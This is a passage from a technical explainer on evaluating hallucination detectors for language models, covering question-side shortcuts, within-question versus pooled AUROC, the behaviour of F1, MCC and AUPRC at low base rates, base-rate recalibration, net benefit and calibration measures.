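Published results for hallucination detectors show the same effect. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined a detector called ReDeEP in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. ReDeEP uses a model's internal signals to estimate whether an answer draws on the supplied text or on the model's stored knowledge. They used RAGTruth, a human-labelled collection of answers that models wrote from supplied material for three tasks: turning structured data into text, answering questions, and summarising.

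The tasks have different base rates. With LLaMA-2 7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-text answers, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. ReDeEP's AUROC was higher over the whole collection than within any single task for all three models in this table.

| Model that wrote the answers | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
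| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For LLaMA-2 7B, ReDeEP did worse than chance on the data-to-text answers. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. It scored 0.71 overall, close to ReDeEP's 0.73, without using the content of the answers. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON-formatted data, and a simple probe could recognise them perfectly from the model's hidden states, so a detector that uses those states could easily learn the same rule.

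Only part of the measured performance comes from judging individual answers. A linear probe on LLaMA-2 7B's hidden states scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task, and 0.80 overall. The probe does detect something about individual answers, but a good deal less than a reader would expect from the 0.80 alone.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

Even within one task, some questions are easier than others. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, list several features of a question that help to predict whether a model will answer it correctly:

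- **Subject.** On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, LLaMA-3-8B got nearly everything right in some subject areas and nearly everything wrong in others.
- **Type of question.** On Mintaka, a set of more complex questions, the same model was right on 73% of yes/no questions but only 40% of those with a numerical answer. A guess at a yes/no question is right half the time.
- **Incomplete answer keys.** ParaRel asks which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics". He was also a mathematician, but "mathematics" counts as a hallucination. A detector can learn to flag any answer to a question about someone's field of work.
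- **Time.** Models tend to get questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?" wrong because the answer keeps changing.

Seo and colleagues call these question-side shortcuts. Removing them by hand is difficult because nobody has a complete list, so the researchers devised a measure of their combined effect, the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. It works as follows:

1. LLaMA-3-8B answers every question, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
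2. They train a small neural network to predict these marks from LLaMA's hidden state just before it starts its answer. The network's AUROC on test questions is the score that a paper would normally report.
3. They give the text of each question to sBERT, a small model with 22.7 million parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They train another network to predict LLaMA's marks from those numbers. This network has no access to LLaMA, and its AUROC is the AQE.
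4. They subtract the AQE from the normal score. What remains is their estimate of how much the prediction owes to information about LLaMA itself, such as whether it knows the answer.

They ran this on the original test sets and on versions that remove some of the shortcuts. For ParaRel and for Explain, a set of requests for longer explanations, they tested the networks on subjects absent from the training data. For HotpotQA, whose questions mostly require combining facts, they removed the questions that offer a choice between two options. For Mintaka, they removed yes/no and numerical questions and again tested on new subjects.

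| Test set | Question only (AQE), original | LLaMA's hidden state, original | Question only (AQE), revised | LLaMA's hidden state, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.554 | 0.732 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.686 |

On the original ParaRel, a network that knows nothing about LLaMA predicts its errors with an AUROC of 0.83. Access to LLaMA's hidden state adds only 0.06. The result is similar for the much larger LLaMA-3-70B, where the two scores are 0.86 and 0.90. (For HotpotQA the paper also gives an AQE of 0.684, but this is identical to its figure for another test set, HaluEval, and looks like a copying error.)

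Every score falls on the revised test sets. The hidden state's contribution rises to 0.13 on ParaRel and from 0.10 to 0.18 on HotpotQA, and hardly changes on Mintaka. On Explain it falls from 0.15 to 0.07, so for longer answers, most of what the network learned about LLaMA does not seem to carry over to new subjects.

The choice of test set can also change which method looks better. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word and used the probabilities for its first token as a simple confidence score. On the original ParaRel, this method scored 0.69, far behind the hidden-state network's 0.89. On new subjects, it scored 0.73, slightly ahead of the network's 0.70.

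The subtraction in the last step is rough. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so when the question alone gives 0.83, other information can add at most 0.17. The question and the hidden state may also overlap in the information they contain. If LLaMA has learned little history, its hidden state may reflect that gap, but subtracting counts the whole overlap as the question's contribution. The AQE therefore measures how well a detector could do without information about the model, not how much a particular detector relies on the question. Testing on new subjects also makes prediction harder for any trained network, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop in its score. Seo and colleagues limit their conclusions to factual recall and do not extend them to multi-step reasoning.

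### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing only answers to the same question removes its effect more directly. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easier question right nine times and the harder one right once. Every answer to the easier question gets a confidence score of 1, and every answer to the harder one gets 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC for each question separately is 0.5, because right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

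Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, published in October, made this comparison for several hallucination detectors. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B answer each question ten times, and labelled an answer as hallucinated if it was too unlike the reference answers. Besides the pooled AUROC, they calculated a within-question AUROC:

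within-question AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs,

where each pair consists of a hallucinated and a correct answer to the same question.

Many detectors, including semantic entropy, give every answer to a question the same score. Every pair is then a tie, so the within-question AUROC is 0.50 by construction. For example, a method that measures how similar the wording of the answers is had a pooled AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen on TyDiQA-GP, a set of questions that come with a passage containing the answer, but a within-question AUROC of 0.50. The method is meant to detect whether the model is unsure about a question, so the 0.50 does not mean it has failed, but the 0.73 is no evidence that it can tell which of the ten answers to a question are wrong.

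The remaining detectors score each answer separately. *HARP* (2025) introduced one that uses the parts of a model's hidden state with the least direct effect on the next token. ACT-ViT applies a type of neural network common in image recognition to hidden states from many layers and tokens. LOTUS, Sharma and colleagues' own method, compresses the hidden states before classifying them. All three train on labelled answers. The other test set is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

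| Detector and model | TruthfulQA, pooled | TruthfulQA, within question | TyDiQA-GP, pooled | TyDiQA-GP, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, Qwen | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
| HARP, LLaMA | 0.796 | 0.678 | 0.750 | 0.759 |
| ACT-ViT, Qwen | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| ACT-ViT, LLaMA | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.794 | 0.805 |
| LOTUS, Qwen | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| LOTUS, LLaMA | 0.892 | 0.827 | 0.825 | 0.813 |

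On TruthfulQA, all three detectors score lower within questions than when all answers are pooled. HARP drops most, by about 0.10 for Qwen and 0.12 for LLaMA. On TyDiQA-GP the two scores are close, possibly because the passage supplies the answer, so it matters less whether the model already knew it. Pooling can also understate a new method's lead. On TruthfulQA with Qwen, LOTUS leads HARP by 0.10 when all answers are pooled and by 0.14 within questions.

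HARP's result for Qwen on TruthfulQA also depends heavily on the evaluation method. The published AUROC is 0.881, and Sharma and colleagues got 0.852 when they ran the released code on their own answers. That code splits the data by answer, so with ten answers per question, about 94% of questions appear in both the training and the test data. When they put all the answers to a question in the same set, the AUROC fell to 0.775. When they compared only answers to the same question, it was 0.678.

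The within-question measure can use only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. It therefore leaves out any misconception that the model repeats in all ten answers, though this may be the error that a user most needs to know about. Leaving out the other questions also makes the sample smaller and the results less certain. For HARP with LLaMA on TruthfulQA, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.08.

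Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models, including Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-20B. They studied confidence scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with 512 answers to each question. Their best type of score compares the model's most probable next token with its twentieth most probable. On average, it ranked 80.1% of pairs from different questions correctly, but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the result for different questions, because 99% of all pairs came from different questions.

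Some of this gap comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that, when two questions were ranked by the model's average confidence, the order matched their shares of correct answers 74% of the time. Without the all-right and all-wrong questions, this fell to 67%. The corresponding figure within questions, giving each question equal weight, was 62%, and the difference between 67% and 62% could be due to chance. The all-right and all-wrong questions affect the result in much the same way as the easy claims in the 1,000-claim example.

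### When it is enough to know which questions are hard

A detector that only recognises hard questions can still be useful. A chatbot that has to decide whether to answer a question needs an estimate of how likely it is to get the question wrong, but it may not need to distinguish between two possible answers. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) uses a measure designed for this purpose, rejection accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the questions left after a detector removes the most suspicious ones. Such a measure should reward a detector for telling hard questions from easy ones.

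Knowing which questions are hard can also save computation. Zhou and colleagues had models answer each question repeatedly and took a vote. They stopped once 32 answers had begun with high confidence, or after 256 answers in total, so hard questions got more attempts. Compared with always drawing 256 answers, this generated 82.4% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 78.4%. Giving more weight to answers that ended with high confidence then raised accuracy to 79.5%, a gain that came from distinguishing between answers to the same question rather than from identifying hard questions.

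The within-question measure is the relevant one for choosing between answers. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of obtaining a model's confidence and used each to weight the model's votes. The four methods gave the correct answer the higher confidence in 52% to 62% of same-question pairs. On average, ten weighted answers were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones with the best method and 11.1 with the worst.

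A detector can also pick up both how hard a question is and whether a particular answer is right. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on a small model's hidden states during the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic puzzles. Simple facts about the puzzle, combined with the model's token probabilities, predicted the model's errors about as well as the probe did. Yet when the model gave one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, though this was based on only 73 pairs. A similar test on school mathematics was inconclusive. In a separate test, Kirin used a probe to withhold the 30% of answers rated least reliable, which raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 percentage points.

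A model that abstains based on a detector that is often wrong will also withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of questions wrong, with a confidence score whose AUROC is 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% would mean discarding 52% of the correct answers. This loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

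In the 1,000-claim example, withholding every risky claim would remove 60 of the 68 false claims and leave a text that is 99% true, but it would also remove all 140 true risky claims. A biography of Flaherty might keep the statement that he is an actor but lose his date of birth and all his film credits. A reader who wants those details needs a detector that can tell true risky claims from false ones, and the AUROC for that comparison is 0.70 rather than 0.92.

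Abstention also works only if the kinds of questions that were hard for the chatbot in the test are also hard for it when users ask them. A model's weakness in history should carry over, but some differences in difficulty exist only in the test set. A detector trained on ParaRel may learn that answers about a person's field of work are usually wrong, because correct answers missing from the answer key were marked wrong. A chatbot that used this detector would refuse to say what Daniel Bernoulli worked on, even if it could answer correctly.

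## Which metrics are informative when few claims are false?

Test sets full of easy claims usually contain few hallucinations, and they inflate accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC. Researchers with such data often report other metrics, mainly F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To interpret any of these, a reader needs to know what a detector with no skill would score.

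### F1, the Matthews correlation and the positive class

F1 is the harmonic mean of detector precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

True negatives don't appear in the formula for F1, so a detector gets no credit for leaving easy true claims unflagged. A program that flags nothing scores 0, and one that flags everything scores 2π / (1 + π), where π is the base rate. Flagging everything therefore scores 0.02 when 1% of claims are hallucinated and 0.67 when half are. An F1 of 0.6 would be very good at a base rate of 1%, but worse than flagging everything at 50%.

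The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between a detector's flags and the true labels, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Random flagging scores 0 on average. If a detector flags every claim or none, the formula gives 0/0, which researchers usually count as 0.

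F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. We have used "hallucinated" so far, but some researchers use "supported". In the example with 1,000 claims, 6.8% of them false, this choice greatly changes F1.

| Program | F1, "hallucinated" positive | F1, "supported" positive | Average of the two | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector | 0.53 | 0.959 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Calls every claim supported | 0 | 0.965 | 0.48 | 0 |
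| Flags every claim | 0.13 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

With "supported" as the positive class, a program that never finds an error beats the detector. MCC is the same whichever class is positive.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. *EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to search for evidence and verify claims, uses macro-F1 as its main score because most of the claims in its data are supported. It also reports the share of unsupported claims that the verifier labels as supported, which is one minus the recall on unsupported claims.

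Macro-F1 gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, so the rare class can decide how models rank. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), models judged whether the evidence supported a scientific claim, contradicted it or could not settle it. Only 7.5% of the claims were contradicted. The language models had similar F1 scores on the two common classes, but on contradicted claims Qwen3 scored 0.78, Llama 3.1 0.51 and Mistral 0.31. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, found 89% of the contradicted claims, but only 15% of the claims it labelled "contradicted" really were. Its F1 for that class is therefore about 0.26, not far above the 0.14 it would get by labelling every claim contradicted.

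F1 for the hallucinated class is useless on a text with no errors because the detector has nothing to find. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) therefore score error-free mathematical solutions separately, by the share of tokens that the detector leaves unflagged. On the Math-500 problems, training the small model Qwen3-0.6B as a detector lowered its score on error-free solutions from 98.9% to 94.8% but raised its F1 on solutions with errors from 9.9% to 63.6%. The untrained model did better on the error-free solutions because it flagged very few tokens in either set.

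Lin and colleagues checked 1,161 real peer reviews, which contained 20 hallucinations. The results show how much the metrics can differ. The last three columns can be calculated from the counts.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 100% | 22.1% | 89% | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 0.3% | 92% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

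The detectors' balanced accuracies differ by only three points, though one detector raised 252 false alarms and the other raised 3. Lin and colleagues treat recall as the primary measure, and the fine-tuned model scores higher on it.

F1 and MCC scores can't be compared across test sets with different base rates. A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.84 when half the claims are hallucinated and 0.14 when 1% are. Its MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.23.

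Another problem with F1 is that it fixes the balance between missed errors and false alarms regardless of how much harm each does. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures on two criteria, and only F1 failed both. The first was that a measure should give its best expected score to a model that reports the correct probabilities. The second was that it should either be purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of misclassification.

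### Precision over a whole ranking

AUPRC summarises precision over all thresholds. Researchers usually calculate it as average precision. They rank the claims from most to least suspicious, work down the list, note the precision each time they reach a hallucination, and average those values.

Suppose a detector ranks ten claims from most to least likely to be hallucinated, and the two hallucinated claims come second and fifth. Precision is 1/2 at rank two and 2/5 at rank five, so average precision, an estimate of the AUPRC, is 0.45. The AUROC is 0.75, because the detector ranks the hallucinated claim higher in 12 of the 16 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct claim. On a large test set, random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate of hallucinated claims.

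A developer who has to catch most hallucinations can instead report precision at a fixed recall. They lower the threshold until the detector catches, say, 90% of the hallucinations, and then measure what share of the flagged claims are hallucinations. Random scores would again give a precision equal to the base rate.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports precision at 90% recall for detectors of medical hallucinations. For two models, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, it was about 0.74. If a tenth of the answers were hallucinated, that would imply a false positive rate of 3.5%, which is very good. If half were hallucinated, the rate would be 32%, and if 74% were, the detectors would be no better than chance.

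Van Calster and colleagues object to setting any minimum recall. If a test must find 90% of cancers, the number of false alarms depends on the base rate and the test, and at some point the extra false alarms do more harm than finding the last few cases does good.

### Does AUROC look too good when hallucinations are rare?

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that AUROC doesn't show how much false alarms outnumber correct flags when positives are rare. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive items and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At 50% recall, one classifier had a false positive rate of 16%, so its 500 correct flags came with 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Its AUROC was 0.8 in both cases.

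They also built a second classifier with the same AUROC of 0.8 but better performance at the top of its ranking. With ten negatives for each positive, their score distributions imply a precision at 50% recall of 44% for this classifier and 24% for the first. The second classifier has the higher AUPRC and is the right choice for a user who checks only the top of the list. At 90% recall, however, its precision is 12%, compared with 17% for the first, so a user who needs to catch nearly everything should choose the first classifier despite its lower AUPRC.

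The two metrics can also rank programs differently on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested programs that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes. Only 111 of the 13,555 candidates were real. RNAmicro had the best AUROC (0.886) but an AUPRC of 0.054, while MiRFinder had the best AUPRC (0.106) and an AUROC of 0.772.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that many researchers have drawn from such results, that AUPRC is better whenever positives are rare. They found the rule in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it. Their argument starts from a pair of formulas. Let t be the suspicion score of a randomly chosen hallucinated claim, FPR(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and E the average over all such claims. Then

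AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)],

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / share of all claims scoring above t].

AUROC and AUPRC both average the false positive rate across thresholds, but AUPRC first divides it by the share of claims flagged at each threshold. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there count for more in AUPRC. In the ten-claim list, swapping the first and second claims raises average precision from 0.45 to 0.70, while swapping the fourth and fifth raises it only to 0.50. Either swap raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

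This difference exists at any base rate, so McDermott and colleagues recommend choosing the metric by how the detector will be used. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and people act only on the highest scores, and AUROC when misses are a serious problem or the use is not yet known.

AUPRC can also favour groups with a high base rate. This has been proved for the case where scores in the lower-rate group are accurate probabilities and positives there are extremely rare. A simulation started with two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made whichever small change to the ranking raised AUPRC most. The 5% group improved much more, and in one version the 1% group got worse. Choosing changes by AUROC instead improved both groups. In tests on four real datasets, evidence of this bias was mixed where the groups had similar base rates and clearer where the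 rates differed more.

This bias could be useful or harmful for hallucination detectors. If one group contains risky claims and the other easy ones, a developer may well want to prioritize improvements on the risky claims. But if a model makes fewer errors in English than in Swahili, choosing a detector by AUPRC could leave English errors harder to catch.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues tested whether a low base rate inflates AUROC. They simulated three classifiers at base rates of 1%, 10% and 50%, and AUROC stayed constant while AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the chance level from AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not make the results comparable across base rates. For users who care about the top of the ranking, they suggest a partial AUROC, calculated only where the false positive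 rate is below, for example, 10%. Van Calster and colleagues likewise see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", though they reject partial AUROC for much the same reason that they reject a minimum recall.

The simulations show the effect of rarity alone, because Richardson and colleagues drew the negative items from the same distribution at every base rate. In tests of hallucination detectors, though, a low base rate often comes from adding easier claims. Adding ten obviously true claims to the bottom of the ten-claim list raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.89 but leaves average precision at 0.45. So AUROC can look too good on such a test set, as Saito and Rehmsmeier warn, but the cause is that the added claims are easy.

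Using AUPRC only partly avoids this effect. In the 1,000-claim example, a program that checks nothing but ranks every risky claim above every easy one, and otherwise scores at random, would have an AUPRC of about 0.28. That is far less impressive than its AUROC of 0.87, but still four times the chance level of 0.068. Dividing AUPRC by the base rate can increase the distortion. When the ten easy claims are added to the list, the base rate halves, so this ratio doubles although the detector is no better.

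### Rare tokens and common errors

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained two classifiers on the hidden states of SmolLM2, a small language model, to find the token where a hallucination begins and the tokens that continue it. Only 265 of the 10,985 test tokens began a hallucination, while continuation tokens were much more common. One classifier classified each token separately, and the other used BERT, an older language model, to process the whole sequence.

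| Target | Classifier | AUROC | AUPRC | Chance level of AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Token by token | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.024 |
| First token | BERT-based | 0.895 | 0.362 | 0.024 |
| Later tokens | Token by token | 0.716 | 0.460 | 0.266 |
| Later tokens | BERT-based | 0.735 | 0.446 | 0.266 |

AUROC shows that the classifiers rank first tokens much better than later ones. Their AUPRC is higher on later tokens mostly because there are more of them. But an AUROC of 0.895 gives little idea of what a user would experience. At the threshold that Gupta and Buscaldi report, the BERT-based classifier finds 23% of the first tokens, and 54% of its flags are right, which means about 61 correct flags and 52 false alarms.

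Which classifier is better at finding first tokens also depends on the metric. The BERT-based one has higher AUPRC and precision, while the simpler one has higher AUROC and F1. The differences are too small to support a choice, since each result comes from a single training run. When Gupta and Buscaldi retrained the simpler classifier on randomly chosen layers of SmolLM2, its AUPRC rose to 0.380 while its AUROC fell to 0.854.

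When most answers are hallucinated, AUPRC can make a bad detector look good. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on models that answer questions about images of the gut. One detector, RadFlag, compares the model's main answer with other answers it gives to the same question. On MedGemma-4B, RadFlag had an AUPRC of 73%, but 76.5% of this model's answers were hallucinated, so random scores would have had a higher AUPRC. RadFlag's AUROC was 37%, which means it tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones.

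On another model, Lingshu-32B, only 44.1% of answers were hallucinated. RadFlag's AUROC was higher than on MedGemma, at 45%, but its AUPRC was lower, at 39%. Its AUROC was below chance on both models, yet a reader who compared only the AUPRC figures would conclude that RadFlag works much better on MedGemma.

A metric's chance level is an average, and scores on a small test set can be far from it. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) scored random predictions at class ratios from 99:1 to 1:99, with 100 runs at each ratio. AUPRC followed the base rate, and F1 reached about 0.70 when positives dominated. AUROC and MCC stayed at their no-skill levels on average, but AUROC varied so much that a run could reach about 0.75 by chance.

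Theory predicts variation that large if the test set has only one item of the rarer class. With 68 false claims and 932 true ones, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of 0.036, so reaching 0.75 by luck would be practically impossible. With the 20 hallucinations in Lin and colleagues' 1,161 reviews, the standard deviation would be 0.065. A low base rate is therefore much less of a problem for AUROC if the test set is large enough to contain many hallucinations.

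### Recomputing AUPRC for another base rate

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, offer a way to compare precision-based metrics across test sets. They choose a reference base rate π₀ and give each false positive the weight it would have at that rate:

adjusted precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)).

Replacing precision with adjusted precision in the usual formulas gives adjusted F1 or adjusted average precision. Siblini and colleagues call this adjustment "calibration", but it is unrelated to whether a detector's stated confidence is accurate.

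The ten-claim list has a base rate of 20%. Estimating its average precision at a base rate of 5% requires a weight of 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 4.75. Precision at the first hallucination becomes 1 / (1 + 4.75) = 0.17, and at the second 2 / (2 + 3 × 4.75) = 0.12. Average precision falls from 0.45 to 0.15. On a set of credit card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, Siblini and colleagues found that the formula's results closely matched those of a slower method, which discards items at random until the data has the desired base rate.

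The adjustment changes the comparison between two language models in Gupta and Buscaldi's results. One of their classifiers had an F1 of 0.35 for first tokens in SmolLM2's answers and 0.28 for those in the larger Mistral 7B's answers. But first tokens made up only 0.48% of the Mistral data, a fifth of their share in the SmolLM2 data. At SmolLM2's base rate, precision on Mistral would rise from 41% to 78%, and F1 would rise to 0.33. Most of the apparent drop in performance comes from the base rate, though Mistral's test set had only 57 first tokens and its questions came from a different collection.

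The choice of reference rate can change which detector has the higher average precision. The base rate cannot change how detectors rank by precision at a single threshold, but average precision combines many thresholds. Suppose detector A ranks the only two hallucinations first and tenth, and detector B ranks them second and third. Average precision is then 0.60 for A and 0.58 for B. If the reference rate doubles the ratio of false to true claims, and each detector's true and false positive rates stay the same, average precision becomes 0.67 for A and 0.73 for B.

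| Reference base rate | A's average precision | B's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The rarer hallucinations are, the more A benefits from ranking one first, even though its AUROC is 0.50 and B's is 0.88. Siblini and colleagues recommend a reference rate close to the rate users will encounter. The adjustment assumes that the claims themselves stay the same, so it cannot correct for a test set with easier claims than users will see.

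### Choosing a metric

| Practical question | Metric |
|---|---|
| How far can a reader trust a flag? | Detector precision, recomputed for the base rate in use |
| How many hallucinations get through? | Recall, with the number of hallucinations tested |
| Which detector ranks claims better, if its use is still undecided? | AUROC, calculated on risky claims alone |
| Which is better if people can check only the most suspicious claims? | Precision among as many claims as they can check, or AUPRC |
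| How many false alarms come with catching 90% of hallucinations? | Precision at 90% recall |
| Which is better at a set threshold, on the same test set? | MCC, or F1 with "hallucinated" as the positive class |
| Is the detector worth using at all? | Net benefit |

Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend, puts a price on false alarms:

net benefit = (TP − c × FP) / number of claims,

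where c is the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the value of catching a hallucination. In their medical example, doctors accept up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each cancer they treat properly, so c is 1/9. At that price, the imaginary detector's net benefit on the 1,000 claims is 0.038. Checking every claim by hand scores −0.036, and checking none scores 0.

If catching a false claim is worth more than about 36 unnecessary checks, checking everything by hand is better than using the detector. The detector looks useful over a wide range of these values mainly because it spares people from checking easy claims. On the 200 risky claims alone, checking everything is better if a catch is worth more than about 4.4 unnecessary checks.

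## Can easy claims hide poor calibration?

Net benefit uses a threshold based on how many unnecessary checks a user would accept to catch one false claim. A user who would accept four should check every claim that has at least a 20% chance of being false. This works only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the claims it rates as 20% likely to be false are false. AUROC does not measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every suspicion score by ten would leave it unchanged.

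### Two measures of calibration

Papers on calibration usually report confidence that a claim or answer is right, which is one minus the chance that it is wrong. The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the claims into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

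ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

The Brier score is the mean squared error over individual claims:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the confidence in claim i, and zᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better for both.

In the 1,000-claim example, 99% of the 800 easy claims and 70% of the 200 risky ones are true. Suppose a detector has a confidence of 0.97 in every easy claim and 0.90 in every risky one. Then

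ECE = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056.

On the risky claims alone, the ECE is 0.20. Kim and colleagues count an ECE below 0.05 as excellent and one above 0.2 as unreliable, so the detector looks nearly excellent overall but borderline unreliable on the risky claims. It gives each risky claim only a 10% chance of being false, so a user with the 20% rule would check none of them and miss 60 false claims.

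| Easy claims | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.130 |
| 80% | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| 95% | 0.029 | 0.022 |

A program that gave every claim a confidence of 50% would also get the Brier score of 0.25 seen on risky claims. If every claim in a group has confidence c and a share p of them are true, the group's Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². This gives 0.21 + 0.04 for the risky claims and 0.0099 + 0.0004 for the easy ones. Only the second term measures miscalibration, so adding easy claims would lower the Brier score even if the detector were perfectly calibrated on both kinds.

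ECE also depends on the bins, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out. If one bin held both the easy and the risky claims, its average confidence would be 0.956 and its accuracy 0.932, so ECE would be only 0.024. Underconfidence in the easy claims would partly cancel overconfidence in the risky ones. Even with suitable bins, an ECE of 0.05 can come from moderate errors at every level of confidence or from a small cluster of very confident mistakes, which *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) considers more dangerous.

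### Confidence changes too little with difficulty

Psychologists have long known that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in eleven models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

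In a test called LifeEval, a model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age. It also states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers can vary the difficulty without changing the type of question. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

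Averaging over all questions can hide poor calibration. GPT-o3's average confidence was 54.1% and its average accuracy 54.2%, with an ECE of 0.029. Yet its overconfidence rose by about 0.19 percentage points for each point of difficulty. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as one minus the best achievable probability of success. For Claude Haiku 3, an older model, overconfidence rose by almost a full point for each point of difficulty, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

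A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does. If so, any imperfect detector will tend to be overconfident on risky claims. But guessing a lifespan is an unusual task because no one can predict the answers to its hard questions, whereas a risky factual claim may be easy to settle with the right source.

A model can also perform well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second-best model but had an expected calibration error of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2.

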